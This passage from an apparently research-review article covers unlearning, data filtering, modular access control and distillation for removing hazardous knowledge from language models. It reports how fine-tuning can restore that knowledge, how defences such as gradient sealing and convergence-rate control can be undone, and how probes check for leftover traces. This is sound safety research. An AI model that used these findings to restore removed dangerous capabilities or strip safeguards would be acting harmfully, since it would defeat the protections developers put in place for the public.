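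The last column uses the model trained on the most strictly filtered data to represent one that never learned the material, although it may have picked up some biology from other articles. By this measure, RMU gave only a seventh of the protection that such a model would have had, whereas SGTM gave all of it. Part of SGTM's resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance. SGTM needed about 5 percent more computation to reach a given level of general performance, and the model had only 254 million parameters.

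*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended localization to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject, so a developer can train a model once and then switch subjects on or off for different users. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as filtering its subject out of the training data. The models resisted later fine-tuning about as well as filtered models and much better than unlearned ones. The main experiments used only about half a million fine-tuning tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that much more data would restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

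Both methods require training from scratch. REX applies the idea to a finished model, where knowledge has already spread through the network. This is why deleting only the new experts left Intern-S2 with a biology score of 64.3 percent.

Distillation replaces the weights instead. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a randomly initialised network to imitate an unlearned model. The new network also lacks the unwanted ability, but relearns it much more slowly than the unlearned model does. The experiments covered Korean and arithmetic and used a fully retrained model as the standard. The result fits the idea that unlearning changes a model's outputs but leaves traces in its weights that help it relearn the ability. The new network learns only from the outputs, so nothing in its training pushes it to acquire those traces. It also starts from random weights, so the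 theorem about subliminal learning, which relies on shared weights, does not apply.

### How far ignorance protects

*Removing Information Content* also raises doubts about what the amount of retraining needed for recovery means. Rosati and colleagues took the published models from *Deep Ignorance* and changed some of their weights without changing any output. They then trained each version for 293 steps on biology questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training and the typical number of steps needed to reach 60 percent on the training questions.

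| Model | Training questions | New questions | Steps to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as published | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

As published, the unfiltered model has a relative recovery cost of 125/150, or 0.83. The rewriting raises it to 225/150, or 1.5, so a model trained on the material seems harder to teach than one that wasn't. Recovery cost therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as what the model has learned.

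Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, which is more than the table supports. The rewritten filtered model caught up on the training questions but not clearly on new ones, where it scored 54.0 percent against 60.0. Each model had only three runs, and the results varied considerably between them. The experiment also covered only 293 steps, compared with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used. It does show that a single training set-up can't establish how much protection filtering gives.

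Some researchers deliberately try to slow later training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) change the weights so that the outputs stay the same but the loss becomes much more sharply curved. Training must then take smaller steps to remain stable. They prove that this slows ordinary training, but also that someone who understands the defence can undo it, and any other defence in the same broad class, with overhead that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Such methods can prevent a user from weakening a safeguard by accident, but they can't be relied on against a determined opponent.

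Li and colleagues propose a defence called gradient sealing, which tries to block particular routes to relearning. It finds neurons that become more active when a copy of the model learns forbidden material, then pushes their inputs into a range where the neurons barely respond to small changes, so little gradient should pass through them. On WMDP biology, the sealed model scored 34.1 percent after 125 steps of retraining, compared with 65.4 percent for an undefended model. But a model treated with RMU scored 34.8 percent in the same test, so sealing added little there.

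Whether a safety edit lasts also depends on how well the developer anticipates the later training data. With Qwen3.5-9B, sealing halved the amount of forbidden text the model could reproduce when the developer and the later trainer used the same data. When they used different facts about the same authors, the sealed model did slightly worse than the undefended one (92.9 versus 90.9 percent). Sealing did help in a smaller model, but its lead over the other methods shrank as training continued. At release, sealing had made the selected neurons only about a quarter less responsive to small changes, so the routes were only partly closed.

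### Checking whether an edit will last

A developer who wants to know whether an edit will last should measure behaviour as well as weights, since measuring the weights alone would have missed the return of the refusals. The model's activations provide a further check. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to distinguish text the model had memorised from similar text it hadn't. Five unlearning methods stopped a small test model from reciting a sentence, but a probe could still distinguish the two kinds of text perfectly.

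A surviving trace of this kind doesn't show that the behaviour will return. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from a language model's activations, most of the trace disappeared at that layer, but the model kept reciting. A probe's raw accuracy can also mislead. If an edit reverses the direction that separates the two kinds of text, the probe may get almost every answer wrong. This looks like successful removal, but reversing the probe's answers would make almost all of them correct. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy, whichever is higher, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

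The edited model also needs controls that go through the same further training. One is an unedited copy, as in the refusal experiments. If the edit removes knowledge, another is a model that never learned the material, which gives an upper limit on how much training relearning could take if removal were the only protection. A third is a model with an edit of the same size at random sites, like the random deletion of experts, which tests whether the choice of site mattered.

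The further training should vary in how directly it opposes the edit. Unrelated text, text of a similar form, related harmless text and direct counterexamples can give very different results, as they did in the experiments on invented authors and on deception. The number and size of the training steps matter just as much, so a claim that an edit survives 500 steps means little unless it includes the step size. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, a model unlearned with RMU regained most of its biology score in about 23 steps at the largest step size, but had not fully recovered after 510 steps at the smallest. TAR, a method designed to resist retraining, kept the score near 31 percent for 510 steps at the smallest step size, but lost its effect in about 66 steps at the largest.

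After training, researchers need to locate the mechanism again, because the original direction or set of features may no longer control the behaviour. BLOCK-EM kept its chosen features still, but others became able to cause misalignment. Rupa and Andy refitted their probe's direction every 25 steps in one model because the direction moved during editing. Researchers should also check that removing the new direction from the trained model changes what the model does, since a direction can predict the behaviour without controlling it.

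If the behaviour has returned, the developer can reapply the old edit or make a new one at the new site. Reapplying the stored K-FADE update takes little compute, but it restored only part of the effect, and each repetition could damage other abilities, so the developer has to repeat the general tests. Deleting REX's experts after every round of training is a planned version of the same approach. Both options require control of the weights, so once a model is public, its developer can correct the next release but not the copies that other people have already trained.
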